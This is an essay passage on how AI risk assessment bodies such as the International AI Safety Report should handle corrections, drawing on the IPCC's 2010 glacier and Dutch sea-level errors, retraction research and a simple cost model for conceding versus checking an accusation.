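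The January 2025 edition had at least one candidate for correction, though possibly nobody found an error they thought worth correcting. It cited the Toner-Rodgers paper (reference 713), which MIT disowned that May. The first Key Update came out five months later and covered the same topic. In their article about it, Bengio and colleagues discussed how researchers use AI to generate ideas and design experiments, and called the evidence on productivity mixed. They did not mention that MIT had disowned the best-known study of the question. They could easily have added a sentence saying that reference 713 was no longer reliable.

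A new edition can also drop a subject altogether. Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI, and they note in a footnote that the 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. If the 2025 edition had given a wrong figure for the energy use of data centres, the 2026 edition would not replace it, and the wrong figure would remain the project's most recent. Updates on single subjects have the same limitation, since a reader would not look in the UN panel's brief on AI agents for a correction about farming or schools.

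The project has handled a change better in its publicity than in its reports. On 5 February 2026, two days after the launch, a news wire reissued a press release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). A notice at the top named the original release, gave its date, said that the office had made changes, and promised further details at the end. The 220-page report itself seems to have nothing comparable, though the wire service presumably adds such notices for every customer.

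### Whether corrections reach readers

Publishing a correction does not guarantee that anyone acts on it. Hsiao and Schneider (2021), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, collected 13,252 passages from biomedical articles that cited a paper after its retraction. Only 722 of them (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. The rest cited the papers in much the same way as passages written before the retraction.

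A study of medical reviews is closer to an assessment body's situation. In *An investigation into the impact and implications of published papers from retracted research*, Avenell and colleagues (2019) started from 12 reports of clinical trials that journals had retracted for misconduct, and found 68 reviews, guidelines and trials that cited them. They judged that 13 of the reviews and guidelines would probably reach different findings without the retracted reports, and that another eight might. By 2018, only one of the 68 showed any sign that its authors had reassessed it.

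Medicine has better systems than AI for warning people about discredited research. Journals issue formal retractions, and databases such as PubMed attach a warning to the paper's record. Much AI research consists of preprints and company web pages, which their owners can change or delete without telling anyone. But far fewer organisations write international AI assessments than medical reviews, so fewer people need to be warned about a discredited source. The medical figures are therefore a reason to expect problems in AI assessments, but can't be used to estimate their scale.

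Psychologists have also studied how corrections affect the people who do see them. In *Sources of the continued influence effect*, Johnson and Seifert (1994) gave people a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many readers remembered the correction but still blamed the fire on the paint and gas. They did so less when the experimenters gave them another cause.

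*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants. Misinformation still influenced people after a correction, but the effect was small on average, with a correlation of about 0.05, where 0 would mean no remaining influence. The corrections undid most of the misinformation's effect.

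These results suggest that it is harder to get people to see a correction than to get them to accept it. The psychologists' participants had to read the correction. Many of the scientists who cited retracted papers had probably never seen a notice, though some may have known about the retraction and not cared. An assessment body should therefore worry less about how an erratum is worded than about where a busy official would see it.

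Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections worked less well when the misinformation came from a credible source, when people had heard it several times, and when time passed before the correction. An assessment body that waits for its next update meets all three conditions, because governments trust it, ministers repeat its findings and the update may be months away. However, corrections worked better when they came from whoever had made the original claim, as the body's own would.

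The warehouse experiment also offers some support to advocates of updates. People give up a false explanation more easily when they have a replacement, which updates are good at providing. The IPCC's officers in 2010 regretted the paragraph about glaciers without giving a better estimate, and newspapers filled the gap. But the experimenters also told their readers plainly that the closet was empty, so an update that gives the new figure without mentioning the old one does only half of what they did.

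### How far the copies travel

Whoever corrects a report also has to correct every copy and translation of the text. The UK government posted the 2025 edition in English on 29 January 2025, and 20 days later added the executive summary in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. A mistake in the summary would then have needed fixing in six files. A mistake in the summary of the *Preliminary Report* from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI would need fixing in eight, because the report's page offers the summary in six languages and the full report, which contains the summary, in two. If the panel corrected only the English, the error would remain in most of the languages in which officials read the summary.

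The bodies can at least edit those files, but other organisations control other copies. Australia's industry department has pages for the 2026 edition and both Key Updates. The UN Economic Commission for Africa reposted the announcement of the thematic brief as *Key risk factors for AI loss of control came together* (2026), on a site with a French version. The Italian site Agenda Digitale hosts a copy of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's July report, and *The Journal of Social Encounters* gave four pages of an issue to the *Preliminary Report* (2026), available to download since August.

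A blogger copied the half-hour sentence word for word, including the word "now", into *AI Safety* (2026) on 3 February, the day the report came out. Readers can tell from the date at the top of the post when "now" was, but someone who quotes the post may leave the date out.

Copies can also contain errors that the original does not. The Australian department's page for the 2026 edition lists the publication date as 3 February 2025, a year too early, and the department did not correct it when it updated the page on 1 June 2026. A reader who believed the date would think the findings were a year older than they are. This matters more in AI than in most fields because, at the current pace, the length of task that AI agents can complete doubles several times in a year.

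The preprint server arXiv, which hosts the 2026 edition and at least the second Key Update, is one of the easier places to make a correction. Authors can post a new version, which readers see by default, and the old versions remain available. The UK government's page is a reasonable second best. A notice there directs readers to the project's own site for updates, although they can still open the old files.

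No assessment body can track down every copy of its report, and trying would make little sense for the Safety Report, which the UK publishes under an open licence so that people will copy it. But the body could print the address of a list of corrections on the first page and at the foot of the summary. Many copies would then include the address, even ones the body doesn't know about. The body could also send errata to the Safety Report's advisory panel, whose members were nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Those members, such as Australia's representative, could pass an erratum to whoever runs the local web page.

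### A regular list of corrections

The two Key Updates could easily have carried a list of corrections, which gives supporters of updates a good reply to the charge that new reports leave old mistakes uncorrected. The writers would add half a page to each update, listing every sentence they had corrected since the last one, with the old text, the new text and the reason. They could list outdated findings separately, so that nobody mistook them for errors. If there was nothing to correct, the writers would say so, and readers would know that someone had checked.

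A regular list of corrections has an advantage over special announcements because officials have less to decide when they fill in the same half page every few months. An official who has to issue a notice about one embarrassing sentence will find reasons to put it off, as the IPCC's leaders did in 2009. The list also puts corrections in a document governments will open anyway, whereas hardly anybody visits an errata page without a reason. The 2026 edition already prints an address for enquiries, so critics have somewhere to write, but its front matter does not explain what happens to a complaint.

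How quickly interim updates can correct errors depends on their schedule. If an error surfaced on a random day between the first two full editions and the next publication corrected it, readers would wait 185 days on average without the Key Updates. With the Key Updates on the dates they actually appeared, the average wait falls to about 100 days and the longest is 259. Spacing the same two updates evenly through the year would have cut the average by more than a third, to about 62 days, and the longest wait to about 123.

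Even 62 days is longer than the 46 that the IPCC took to respond to the BBC's report about the glaciers. That delay is acceptable for a duplicate footnote or a stale percentage, but not for a false claim that a safeguard against biological misuse works, if governments are relying on it in the meantime. The list in the update would also miss people who return to the old report, so the body would have to put the same correction beside the original passage, as the IPCC does in the working versions of its reports.

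Publishing more often also gives a body more chances to make errors. Each update is written faster than a full edition, and people will copy it just as widely. A body that issued four updates a year without listing corrections could easily end up with more uncorrected errors in circulation than one that published a single careful report.

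## The case for admitting an error at once and the case for checking first

Even well-timed updates are weeks or months apart, so an assessment body still has to decide what to do in the first few days after someone accuses it of a serious mistake. Some of the IPCC's critics think a body should admit the mistake within days, in its own words, and give the cause and the correct figure. Many of the scientists who defended the IPCC in 2010 put more weight on establishing the facts and keeping the mistake in proportion. Both groups want real errors corrected, but they disagree about how much a body needs to know before it speaks.

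### Admit it within days

The InterAcademy Council's reviewers complained that the IPCC's statement of 20 January 2010 came more than a month after the press had publicised the glacier error, and that it "did not state whether an error, in fact, had occurred". It also did not indicate whether an erratum would follow. The reviewers were a little severe, since the IPCC's officers did concede that the estimates were "poorly substantiated", but a hurried official could easily have read the statement as they did. The IPCC's leaders blamed a vacant communications post and a breakdown in relations between the Secretariat and the disbanded teams behind the 2007 report. They had some warning of the problem, because a consulting firm they hired in 2005 had recommended setting up a process for answering the media and authorising several people to speak for the IPCC.

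While the IPCC was silent, other people described its error. According to RealClimate's *IPCC errors* (2010), nearly all the media stories called the 2035 claim one of the IPCC's most central predictions, although it was in neither the Summary for Policymakers nor the Synthesis Report. Opponents then searched the rest of the report for more mistakes, and their finds soon had names such as "Africagate" and "Amazongate". *UN warming report riddled with errors in 1 section* (Borenstein, 2010) reported that Roger Pielke Jr., a professor of environmental policy, saw a "systematic breakdown in IPCC procedures" that could mean more errors. If the IPCC had explained in December how one paragraph went wrong, it would have had at least a partial answer to him.

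Some people who trusted the report also wanted its errors admitted quickly. In *An Open Letter from Scientists in the United States*, dated 12 March, Yohe, Schneider and colleagues (2010) insisted that the few misstatements did not undermine the conclusion that humans are warming the planet. But they urged the IPCC to acknowledge errors "rapidly and openly as they become known" and to list them all in an erratum on its website. More than 250 scientists had signed by the time Grist republished the letter.

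Robert Watson, a former IPCC chairman, objected to how many IPCC scientists saw the criticism: they thought it impressive that critics had found only four errors in a volume of nearly a thousand pages. "We cannot take that attitude", he told the Associated Press, because any mistake helps sceptics to undermine confidence in the IPCC (Borenstein, *Scientists seek better way to do climate report*, 2010).

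### Stealing thunder

Researchers who study how organisations handle crises have a theory called "stealing thunder" that favours speed. *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) defines this as publicly confessing a transgression, with or without an apology, before a third party can reveal it.

According to the theory, people believe a source that seems honest, knowledgeable and unbiased. Someone who volunteers damaging information about himself seems honest and unbiased because he is acting against his own interest. Giving details may also help, because people tend to treat scarce information as important, so a full account can make the fault seem less important than a vague one would.

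An organisation often lacks the details in the first days of a crisis. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues suggest that it can instead explain how it found the fault or why it is disclosing the fault. In their experiments, doctors and politicians who did this seemed more trustworthy and credible, but not more expert. This is a drawback for an assessment body, whose authority depends largely on its expertise.

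The theory also applies only when an organisation discloses an error before others do. Once the BBC had reported on 5 December 2009 that the glacier date was wrong, the IPCC could no longer do that. It had its chance to act first in late 2006, if Kaser's warning arrived, and perhaps again when Bagla first raised the date with Pachauri in private. A quick admission in December might still have limited the damage, but the theory can't show that it would have. The theory better supports searching one's own reports for errors and treating private warnings as urgent.

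Other studies suggest further limits on when disclosing first helps. In *An experimental study into the effects of self-disclosure*, companies gained from being the first to disclose their own moral failings but not faulty products, and an honest mistake about glaciers is more like a faulty product. *Softening the blow* (2013) found that companies with a good reputation gained nothing from going first. In *Weathering the crisis* (2016), the tactic worked when participants were not explicitly aware that the company was trying to persuade them. Zhou and Shin compared six pairs of real crises in *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?* and concluded that the tactic may not work equally well in every culture, which matters to a body that reports to governments all over the world.

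### Establish the facts first

The Amazon story of early 2010 is a good reason to check before conceding. Jonathan Leake of *The Sunday Times*, who had co-written the newspaper's glacier story, attacked an IPCC statement that up to 40% of the Amazon's forests could "react drastically" to even a slight fall in rainfall. Like the 2035 claim, this statement was in the second volume of the 2007 report and cited a report by WWF, so anyone who judged by the resemblance would have conceded.

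But the statement about the Amazon was right. According to RealClimate, Nepstad, the scientist whose research WWF's figure was based on, confirmed it. The IPCC's only fault was to cite WWF instead of the peer-reviewed papers. Simon Lewis, another expert on the subject, complained to the press regulator in March, and the newspaper retracted a story by Leake on 20 June, as *Leakegate* (Gavin, 2010) reported that day. If the IPCC had conceded in February, it would have had to withdraw the concession by the summer.

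Even when an accusation is right, an organization can struggle to find the correct figure quickly. In the Dutch case, the IPCC had said that 55% of the country was below sea level. The agency that supplied the figure later explained that 55% of the country was at risk of flooding, with 26% below sea level and another 29% exposed to river floods. The figures also varied with the definition used. An IPCC officer who had promised a corrected number by the next morning could easily have chosen one that also needed correcting.

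Explaining the cause of an error is harder still. In *Drilling Down*, Banerjee and Collins looked at dozens of articles about the glacier error and found none that covered all the relevant issues without adding a substantial mistake. The *Daily Mail* blamed WWF for a division error that WWF had not made, *The New York Times* misquoted the chapter, and even Cogley's letter to *Science* left out the Indian magazine that was probably the IPCC's real source. An official who explained the error within a day or two would probably have made a similar mistake. Banerjee and Collins promised to correct any errors in their own account quickly, and a body that explains an error early could make the same promise.

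Officials who defended the IPCC were more concerned with keeping the error in proportion. Jane Lubchenco, who ran the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, called "the vast majority of conclusions in the IPCC" credible. Yvo de Boer, the head of the UN's climate secretariat, compared the corrected outlook to "the Titanic sinking more slowly than expected". He also acknowledged that the IPCC had violated its procedures and said it must not do so again.

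De Boer defended the conclusions and acknowledged the error at the same time, whereas the IPCC's officers defended another document at length before addressing the error. Readers are more likely to accept a reassurance if it follows the admission and is only a sentence or two long.

The two views overlap. *Scientists Respond to IPCC Backlash* (Inside Climate News, February 2010) carried an open letter whose signers wanted the IPCC's glacier and Dutch errors acknowledged frankly and "rectified properly". A month later, Yohe and colleagues used almost the same sentence but wrote "rectified promptly". They also wanted the IPCC to respond just as rapidly when a reported error was not an error. Somebody has to check the claim first to know that, so their position requires fast checking as well as fast admission.

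### When it pays to wait

This simple calculation is only an illustration of how the two views differ. Let *p* be the chance that the accusation is right, *D* the harm from each day of silence if it is right, and *R* the harm from retracting a concession that turns out to be mistaken. The body can either concede at once or stay silent for *t* days until it learns the truth.

If it concedes at once, it pays *R* only when the accusation is wrong, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*R*. If it waits, it pays *D* a day only when the accusation is right, so the expected cost is *pDt*. Waiting therefore pays only if

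(1 − *p*)*R* > *pDt*

Suppose that retracting a mistaken concession does as much harm as 20 days of silence about a real error, so that *D* is 1 and *R* is 20. The first example resembles the glacier claim in early December 2009, when specialists had identified the mistake and a reporter had published it. If *p* was 0.95, the expected harm was 1 from conceding at once and 0.95 from each day of waiting. A one-day check was just worthwhile, but a two-day check was not. The expected harm from waiting 46 days was about 44.

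The second set resembles an accusation in a hostile newspaper story. If *p* is 0.2, conceding at once has an expected loss of 16 and waiting adds only 0.2 a day, so the body can justify taking up to 80 days.

The limit is one day in the first case and 80 in the second only because *p* differs. People who remember the glacier error and people who remember the Amazon story can draw opposite lessons even if they agree on everything else. The limit also depends on how much harm each day of silence does. If a government is relying on a false claim that a safeguard against biological misuse works, that harm might be ten times as great, and the limit in the second case would fall from 80 days to 8.

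The formula assumes that silence about a false accusation does no harm. But Yohe and colleagues warned that the IPCC could not "let misperceptions fester". If each day of silence about a false accusation does half as much harm as a day of silence about a true one, the 80-day limit falls to about 27 days. The formula also assumes that someone is using the time to find out whether the accusation is true, which the IPCC apparently was not doing in December 2009.

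### What journals do while they investigate

When journal editors cannot yet say whether an article needs a correction or a retraction, they can publish an expression of concern, a notice that the article may be unreliable. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors made the notice a standard tool for biomedical journals in 1997. In *Scientific Misconduct*, the committee advises that an editor may publish one while awaiting the outcome of an inquiry.

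The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, has issued separate guidance on these notices. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports that COPE advises editors to publish one when concerns are "substantial and credible enough to warrant alerting readers" but there is too little information to choose a remedy. COPE also recommends a notice if a credible concern will take "some time (eg several months)" to resolve. The case can end with no change, a correction, a retraction, or an admission that nobody could settle it. COPE's retraction guidelines set no deadline because cases vary so much in length, according to its chair, Nancy Chescheir.

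Editors do not need the authors' consent to publish an expression of concern, whereas the IPCC's authors can block even a plain correction. COPE's grounds for retraction include a review's reliance on corrected or retracted content for its conclusions, according to Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*. A review is the closest thing in a journal to an AI risk assessment, so COPE's standard supports removing any conclusion that rested on a discredited paper.

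An expression of concern without a deadline can leave readers in doubt for years. Vaught, Jordan and Bastian (2017), in *Concern noted*, found 230 notices affecting 300 biomedical papers. Of the cases from the most recent two years, 31% were still open. When a retraction followed, it took a median of 263 days. Nine notices had disappeared from the journals' websites. Journals can take even longer to resolve complaints. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* found that 71% of 891 challenged papers had no decision by April 2024, and that the median time to any outcome was 38 months.

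Editors also tend to publish these notices late. In COPE's *Expressions of Concern*, a collection of forum comments, one contributor explains that people see the notice as a "mini-retraction", so editors wait for the investigation to finish. The contributor would prefer a simple editor's note, which a journal could post early and resolve with a second note.

In June 2024 the publisher Taylor & Francis began adding a similar temporary "currently under investigation" alert to some articles, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher adds temporary online notifications to articles “under investigation”* (2024). The publisher removes the alert when the investigation ends, whatever the result. It uses the alert for significant concerns, especially where readers could come to harm, and is less likely to use it for minor problems or before it has judged whether a complaint is credible.

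People who look for errors in published research mostly liked the idea but found gaps in it. Elisabeth Bik wanted each alert to give a date and identify the part of the article in question, and Rene Aquarius wanted readers to learn the outcome. Kevin Patrick's ad blocker made the alerts hard to see, and they do not appear in the databases that many researchers search for papers. A label can also become too common to be informative. In 2025 the publisher put the notice on over 1,000 articles in a single journal, according to Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues*.

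### A holding notice for assessment bodies

An assessment body could publish a holding notice, a note that someone has challenged a passage and that the body is checking it. Pachauri did something similar in speech around 19 January 2010, when he said, "We are looking into the source of that information, the veracity of it", and promised a position by the end of the week (Black, 2010). The IPCC kept that promise, but nobody put a warning beside the paragraph in the meantime.

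MIT Sloan did the opposite with its ransomware paper, putting an uninformative note where readers would look for the paper. In a good holding notice, the body would quote the challenged sentence, summarise the challenge in a line or two, give the date by which it expects to decide, and advise readers whether to rely on the sentence until then.

The notice would be the second of four stages. The time limits below are suggestions, but they fit the five-week procedure proposed earlier for disputed claims.

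| Stage | What the body does | Possible time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Logs the claim, replies to the person who made it, and checks that it identifies a sentence and offers evidence | 1 day |
| Notice | Posts a dated notice beside the sentence if the claim is credible and will take time to settle | Day 3 |
| Finding | Decides whether the sentence is wrong and publishes its reasons | Day 14, or day 35 if the writers dispute the claim |
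| Erratum with cause | Publishes the old text, the new text and how the mistake happened | The same day as the finding, with more on the cause later if necessary |

For an obvious error such as the 2035 date, the body can skip the notice and withdraw the sentence even before it has a correct figure. If the body finds no error, it should replace the notice with a dated explanation instead of deleting it, because some readers will have seen the warning and will want to know the outcome.

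The earlier illustration can include this third option. Suppose that the check takes 14 days, that a notice removes 80% of the harm of silence about a real error, and that a notice on a correct sentence does 2 units of harm because opponents will quote the notice. The expected harms are then as follows.

| Response | Strong accusation (*p* = 0.95) | Weak accusation (*p* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Concede at once | 1.0 | 16.0 |
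| Say nothing for 14 days | 13.3 | 2.8 |
| Post a notice and decide after 14 days | 2.8 | 2.2 |

The notice avoids the large losses in both columns, which makes it attractive to a body that can't tell which kind of accusation it faces. With these numbers, it has the lowest expected loss when *p* is between about 15% and 87%. Above that range the body should concede, and below it the body should check quietly. The lower limit serves much the same purpose as COPE's requirement that concerns be credible. Without some such limit, weak complaints could lead to a large number of warnings on a report.

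### Who speaks in the meantime

The day before the IPCC's statement, its vice-chairman admitted the glacier mistake while its chairman was still refusing to change anything. Either position was defensible, but because they conflicted, readers could not tell what the IPCC thought.

The InterAcademy Council's reviewers wanted the IPCC to have guidelines on spokespeople and media training for several of its leaders. They worried that if an organisation relies on its chair alone to speak for it, reporters will often be unable to reach anyone, and the public will forget that many people produced the report. They also warned that listeners may mistake a representative's personal opinion for the official position, even when the speaker carefully labels it as personal.

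*Crisis leadership*, a meta-analysis of more than 30 company crises, suggests that a chief executive should speak to revise earlier statements or when people question the organisation's integrity, but should hold back at the height of a crisis. For an ordinary factual error, a named member of the secretariat could therefore post the holding notice and answer questions about it without going beyond its text. The Chair would speak once there was a finding, especially if he had to retract a public defence of the sentence.

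This restraint matters more for Bengio than for most chairs, because reporters could take a passing remark he makes about one body's report as the view of both. The UN panel cannot easily tell members who serve in a personal capacity to keep quiet, but it could ask them to refer reporters to the notice and its date until the check is finished. It could also ask those who wrote the disputed passage not to comment on it at all.

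## How many errors to expect and how often an accusation is right

The chance that an accusation is right, *p*, largely determines whether an assessment body should concede an error, post a holding notice or check quietly. The earlier illustration used example values of *p*. More realistic values depend on how many errors a long report contains and how often critics pick out a real one. The best evidence comes from the IPCC, because a Dutch government agency audited part of its 2007 report and the IPCC publishes its errata.

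### Five errors in a thousand statements

Suppose a report contains *n* checkable statements, each with the same chance *q* of being right. The expected number of errors is *n*(1 − *q*). If the errors are also independent, meaning that an error in one statement doesn't change the chance of an error in another, the chance that the report has no errors is *q*ⁿ.

A report with 1,000 such statements, each 99.5% likely to be right, should contain about five errors. It has a 0.7% chance of containing none and about a 98% chance of containing between one and ten. To have an even chance of an error-free report, the writers would have to be right 99.93% of the time, or make one mistake in about 1,440 statements.

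Real errors are probably not independent. Cogley counted five mistakes in the IPCC's passage on Himalayan glaciers. They most likely clustered because someone who copies one number carelessly copies the next one carelessly too. In the extreme case, the 1,000 statements form 200 paragraphs of five, and each paragraph is either entirely right or entirely wrong. The expected number of errors is still five, but the chance of a report with no errors rises to 37%. A body that confirms one error should therefore recheck the whole paragraph, and anything else from the same source, before it assures readers that the rest is sound.

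### The Dutch audit of 2010

On 28 January 2010, eight days after the IPCC's statement about the glaciers, the Dutch parliament called for an investigation. The environment minister gave the job to the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency (PBL), a government research body, which published *Assessing an IPCC assessment* (2010) that July.

The agency could not check all of the 2007 report's nearly 3,000 pages. It chose the 32 statements in a table of regional impacts in the Synthesis Report's Summary for Policymakers, four for each of eight regions, because policymakers were most likely to see them. Its analysts traced each statement through the longer summaries to the chapter and the papers it cited, and put questions to the IPCC's authors. They called a fault an "error" if it needed an erratum or a fresh assessment, and a "comment" otherwise.

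Only one of the 32 statements contained an error, and it was minor. The IPCC had projected that climate change would expose 75 to 250 million people in Africa to increased water stress by 2020, but the correct range was 90 to 220 million. The error came from adding up the ranges for different parts of Africa. This makes the total range too wide, because the scenario that gives the lowest number in one part may not give the lowest number in another.

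Another seven statements drew comments, three of them major. The worst was the claim that yields from rain-fed farming in some African countries could fall by up to 50% by 2020. PBL could not trace the figure to its original source, and the authors had added it after the last round of review. In other cases the analysts could not follow the authors' reasoning. For example, one study had put the cost of adapting to rising seas at between 0 and 156% of GDP for different African countries, and the IPCC turned this into 5 to 10% for the continent. The authors could explain many of these judgements when asked, but the report did not include the explanations.

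Besides the water-stress range, the analysts found six new inaccurate statements and four wrong references in the eight regional chapters. Together with the already known glacier and sea-level errors, that makes 13. They classed three as major: the glacier error, the Dutch sea-level figure and a passage about anchovy fishing off west Africa. A study had projected that extreme wind and turbulence would become 50 to 60% less frequent, and the IPCC reported this as a 50 to 60% fall in the fishery's productivity. None of the three major errors appeared in a Summary for Policymakers.

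One error in 32 is a rate of about 3%, but with so few statements the true rate could be from under 0.1% to about 16%. The assumed rate of 0.5% falls within that range. Authors and governments had read the 32 statements most closely, so those statements may be more accurate than the rest. The 13 errors in the chapters are a minimum, since PBL did not check the chapters systematically.

PBL's broadest criticism was that the IPCC's authors had chosen mainly harmful effects for the summary table and often highlighted the worst end of a range, though PBL did not count this as an error. The authors reported how many more people climate change would leave short of water, for example, without mentioning that population growth would have a much larger effect. PBL thought it legitimate to concentrate on risks but wanted the IPCC to tell readers it was doing so. An assessment could mislead readers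 in this way even if an audit found no factual errors in it.

Auditors make mistakes too. Pielke (2010), in *Dutch IPCC Report Generally Useful, But Botches US Hurricanes*, thought the audit was more hard-hitting than its press release but wrong about US hurricane losses. The audit also has a small inconsistency in its dates. Its foreword says that the media reported both the glacier and sea-level errors in January 2010, but an annex says that a journalist discovered the sea-level error in February.

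### The agency's own error

PBL had itself supplied one of the errors it was investigating. In mid-2005 a contributor from the agency sent the IPCC the sentence that put 55% of the Netherlands below sea level, when the true share was 26%. The news about the glaciers prompted a check of what the IPCC had written about the Netherlands, and a reporter at the Dutch weekly *Vrij Nederland* found the mistake. On 5 February the Dutch government said it would ask the IPCC to explain the figure, according to *Netherlands adds to UN climate report controversy* (2010).

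In a short notice, *Correction wording flood risks for the Netherlands in IPCC report*, PBL quoted the faulty sentence, gave the page number and the correct figures, and acknowledged that it had supplied the text. Calling the problem one of "wording" somewhat understated it, since the published figure was more than double the correct one. But readers could learn from the notice exactly what was wrong, which they couldn't from the IPCC's statement about the glaciers.

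In the audit, the agency classed its own error as major and cleared the IPCC's lead authors, who had reasonably relied on a Dutch agency for a fact about the Netherlands. It mentioned that a commentary in *Nature* and a Dutch ministry had given similar figures, but did not use this as an excuse.

The IPCC also responded faster than it had over the glaciers. Reuters' *UN climate panel admits Dutch sea level flaw* (2010) reported on 13 February, eight days after the Dutch government's announcement, that the IPCC had issued a background note acknowledging the mistake. The erratum followed on 27 April. The IPCC was presumably faster partly because the agency that had supplied the figure confirmed it was wrong. Asking whoever supplied a disputed number is often the quickest way to find out whether the critic is right.

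### Four accusations against the IPCC

The most prominent failed accusation was about the Amazon. *The Sunday Times* ran its story on 31 January 2010 under a headline about a "bogus rainforest claim" and published a correction 140 days later. In the correction, which Gavin reprints, the newspaper accepted that the IPCC's statement had scientific support. It also admitted that it had heavily edited the article after Simon Lewis, the forest ecologist it quoted, had checked a draft, and that the published version misrepresented him.

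The critics were right on a smaller point about the source. Lewis said in The Ecologist's *Amazon rainforest claims not bogus admits The Sunday Times* that both the IPCC and WWF had been "sloppy when there is no need to be", because good journal papers were available. PBL agreed and classed this as a minor comment. Some readers of Gavin's post objected that the research concerned droughts, whereas the IPCC had written of a "slight" reduction, but Nepstad, who did much of that research, called the statement correct.

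The accusation about African farming is harder to score because the reporting may have been wrong even though the IPCC sentence it criticized was weak. A German newspaper, the *Frankfurter Rundschau*, retracted a story about the accusation that relied on the same *Sunday Times* journalist. But the sentence had an untraceable source and had escaped review, and the IPCC later amended it.

| Statement in the IPCC's 2007 report | Was it wrong? | Was the sourcing poor? |
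|---|---|---|
| Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035 | Yes | Yes |
| 55% of the Netherlands is below sea level | Yes | No, the figure came from a Dutch government agency |
| Up to 40% of the Amazon forest could react drastically to slightly less rain | No | Slightly |
| Yields in some African countries could fall by up to 50% by 2020 | In part, since the IPCC later changed the wording | Yes |

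Two of the four accusations were right about the facts, one was partly right and one was wrong, so *p* is between 50% and 75%. That is much higher than the 20% assumed for a hostile newspaper story in the earlier illustration. But these four became famous after critics had searched thousands of pages for the most damaging examples. Accusations that were quickly disproved presumably got less attention, so the proportion of all accusations that were right was probably lower.

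PBL's public call for errors gives an idea of what arrives without that selection. For one month, the agency invited experts in the Netherlands to report possible errors in the regional chapters through a website, and it received 40 submissions. Most were about the IPCC's volume on physical science, which was outside the audit, and only five concerned the regional chapters. PBL took up two of the five, and neither seems to have produced any of the errors it listed. One was about vague phrases such as "in the Sahelian region". PBL found most of the 11 new errors itself, although the water-stress study's author had already discovered the mistake in that range.

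About 5% of all submissions were useful, as were 40% of those on the subject. The 40% rests on only five submissions and could easily have been 10% or 80%, but it suggests that a secretariat can raise the average quality of claims a great deal just by removing off-topic ones. Outsiders can still help, since a journalist and a few glaciologists had already found two of the three major errors.

In the earlier illustration, a holding notice was the best response when *p* was between about 15% and 87%. A prominent accusation that names a sentence and gives evidence would usually fall in that range. An unsorted submission to a public website would fall below it, so the body should check the submission before posting anything.

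### Errata in recent IPCC reports

The IPCC's errata also help show how common errors are, though they include only the ones somebody found. Its *Errata & Citations* page links to errata for 19 reports, including all four volumes of each of its last three full assessments. Errors can take years to surface. The IPCC last updated the errata for its 1995 assessment in 2012, and those for its 2021 volume on physical science in October 2025.

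By July 2022, the IPCC had listed more than 170 corrections for the 2021 volume. Only five concerned the final published text, and all five were in figures or captions. One figure gave the age of a warm period in thousands of years instead of millions. An infographic about tropical cyclones gave 30% instead of 20%. The other errors were a wrong baseline period, a wrong description of a chart's error bars and two misspelled names.

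The IPCC made the remaining corrections between the draft it distributed to governments and the final version. Roughly 30 fixed citations and 40 changed figures or tables, while most of the others changed wording or numbers in the text. Many were trivial, but some reversed the meaning of a sentence, including two that inserted a missing "not". One figure had understated a range by a factor of ten because of a unit conversion error. A table of how much carbon dioxide the world could still emit gave 120 instead of 210, a transposition like the one that apparently turned 2350 into 2035. In another table, the IPCC replaced two numbers that it had copied correctly from a paper that was wrong.

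Summaries that governments approve also need corrections. The IPCC's *Errata in Climate Change 2022* (2023), for the volume on limiting climate change, has 15 entries for the Summary for Policymakers, though it does not separate errors in the draft from errors in the final text. Some entries only improve the phrasing. A more serious one narrows a statement that changes in demand could cut emissions by 40 to 70% by 2050. The original statement covered all sectors of the economy, and the corrected one covers only buildings, land transport and food.

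The length of a report's errata is a poor basis for ranking it against others, because a long list may mean that the writers were careless or that many people checked their work. The 2021 list mostly reflects checking, since the IPCC fixed nearly all of the errors before final publication.

### Error rates in AI reports

Nobody seems to have published a comparable audit of the International AI Safety Report or the UN panel's Preliminary Report. At four or five checkable statements a page, the 220-page Safety Report would contain about 1,000, so five errors would be unsurprising even if its writers were as careful as the example assumes. That level of care may be harder for them than for the IPCC's authors, because they write faster and rely more on preprints and company documents. The UN panel adds to the risk by issuing briefs before its editors have finished with them, since the IPCC's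 experience suggests that many corrections are made during editing.

A good first step for an auditor would be to check whether each cited work exists, whether it supports the sentence that cites it, and whether anyone has since discredited it. The first check matters more now that some writers use chatbots, which can invent plausible references. But the Toner-Rodgers paper existed, and it presumably supported what the Safety Report cited it for, so only the third check would have caught it, and only after MIT's announcement in May 2025. Following PBL's advice to the IPCC, to cite only papers that a journal has accepted, would have excluded the paper, along with much of the research on AI.

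AI models could now do much of this checking cheaply, but most of their accusations might be wrong. Suppose that 0.5% of the Safety Report's 1,451 references, or about seven, have a real fault. A model that catches 90% of the faults and wrongly flags 2% of the good references would produce about 36 warnings, of which six or seven would be right. So *p* would be about 18%, even though the model judged nearly 98% of the references correctly. A competent human critic who goes through a careful report line by line would also raise many false alarms, because the report contains few real errors.

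Someone would therefore have to look at each warning before acting on it, which is feasible for 36 warnings. The writers should run such a check before publication, when a false alarm takes a few minutes to dismiss and nobody outside hears about it. They should probably use models from more than one company, since they are assessing the companies that make the models.

### Standing audits and rewards

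An assessment body could commission an outside audit of every full report. The Dutch audit took just over five months and had 15 credited researchers, who presumably did not all work on it full time. That is slow for an annual report. A smaller audit would take less work. If tracing one statement takes two hours, one person could trace 100 statements in about five weeks.

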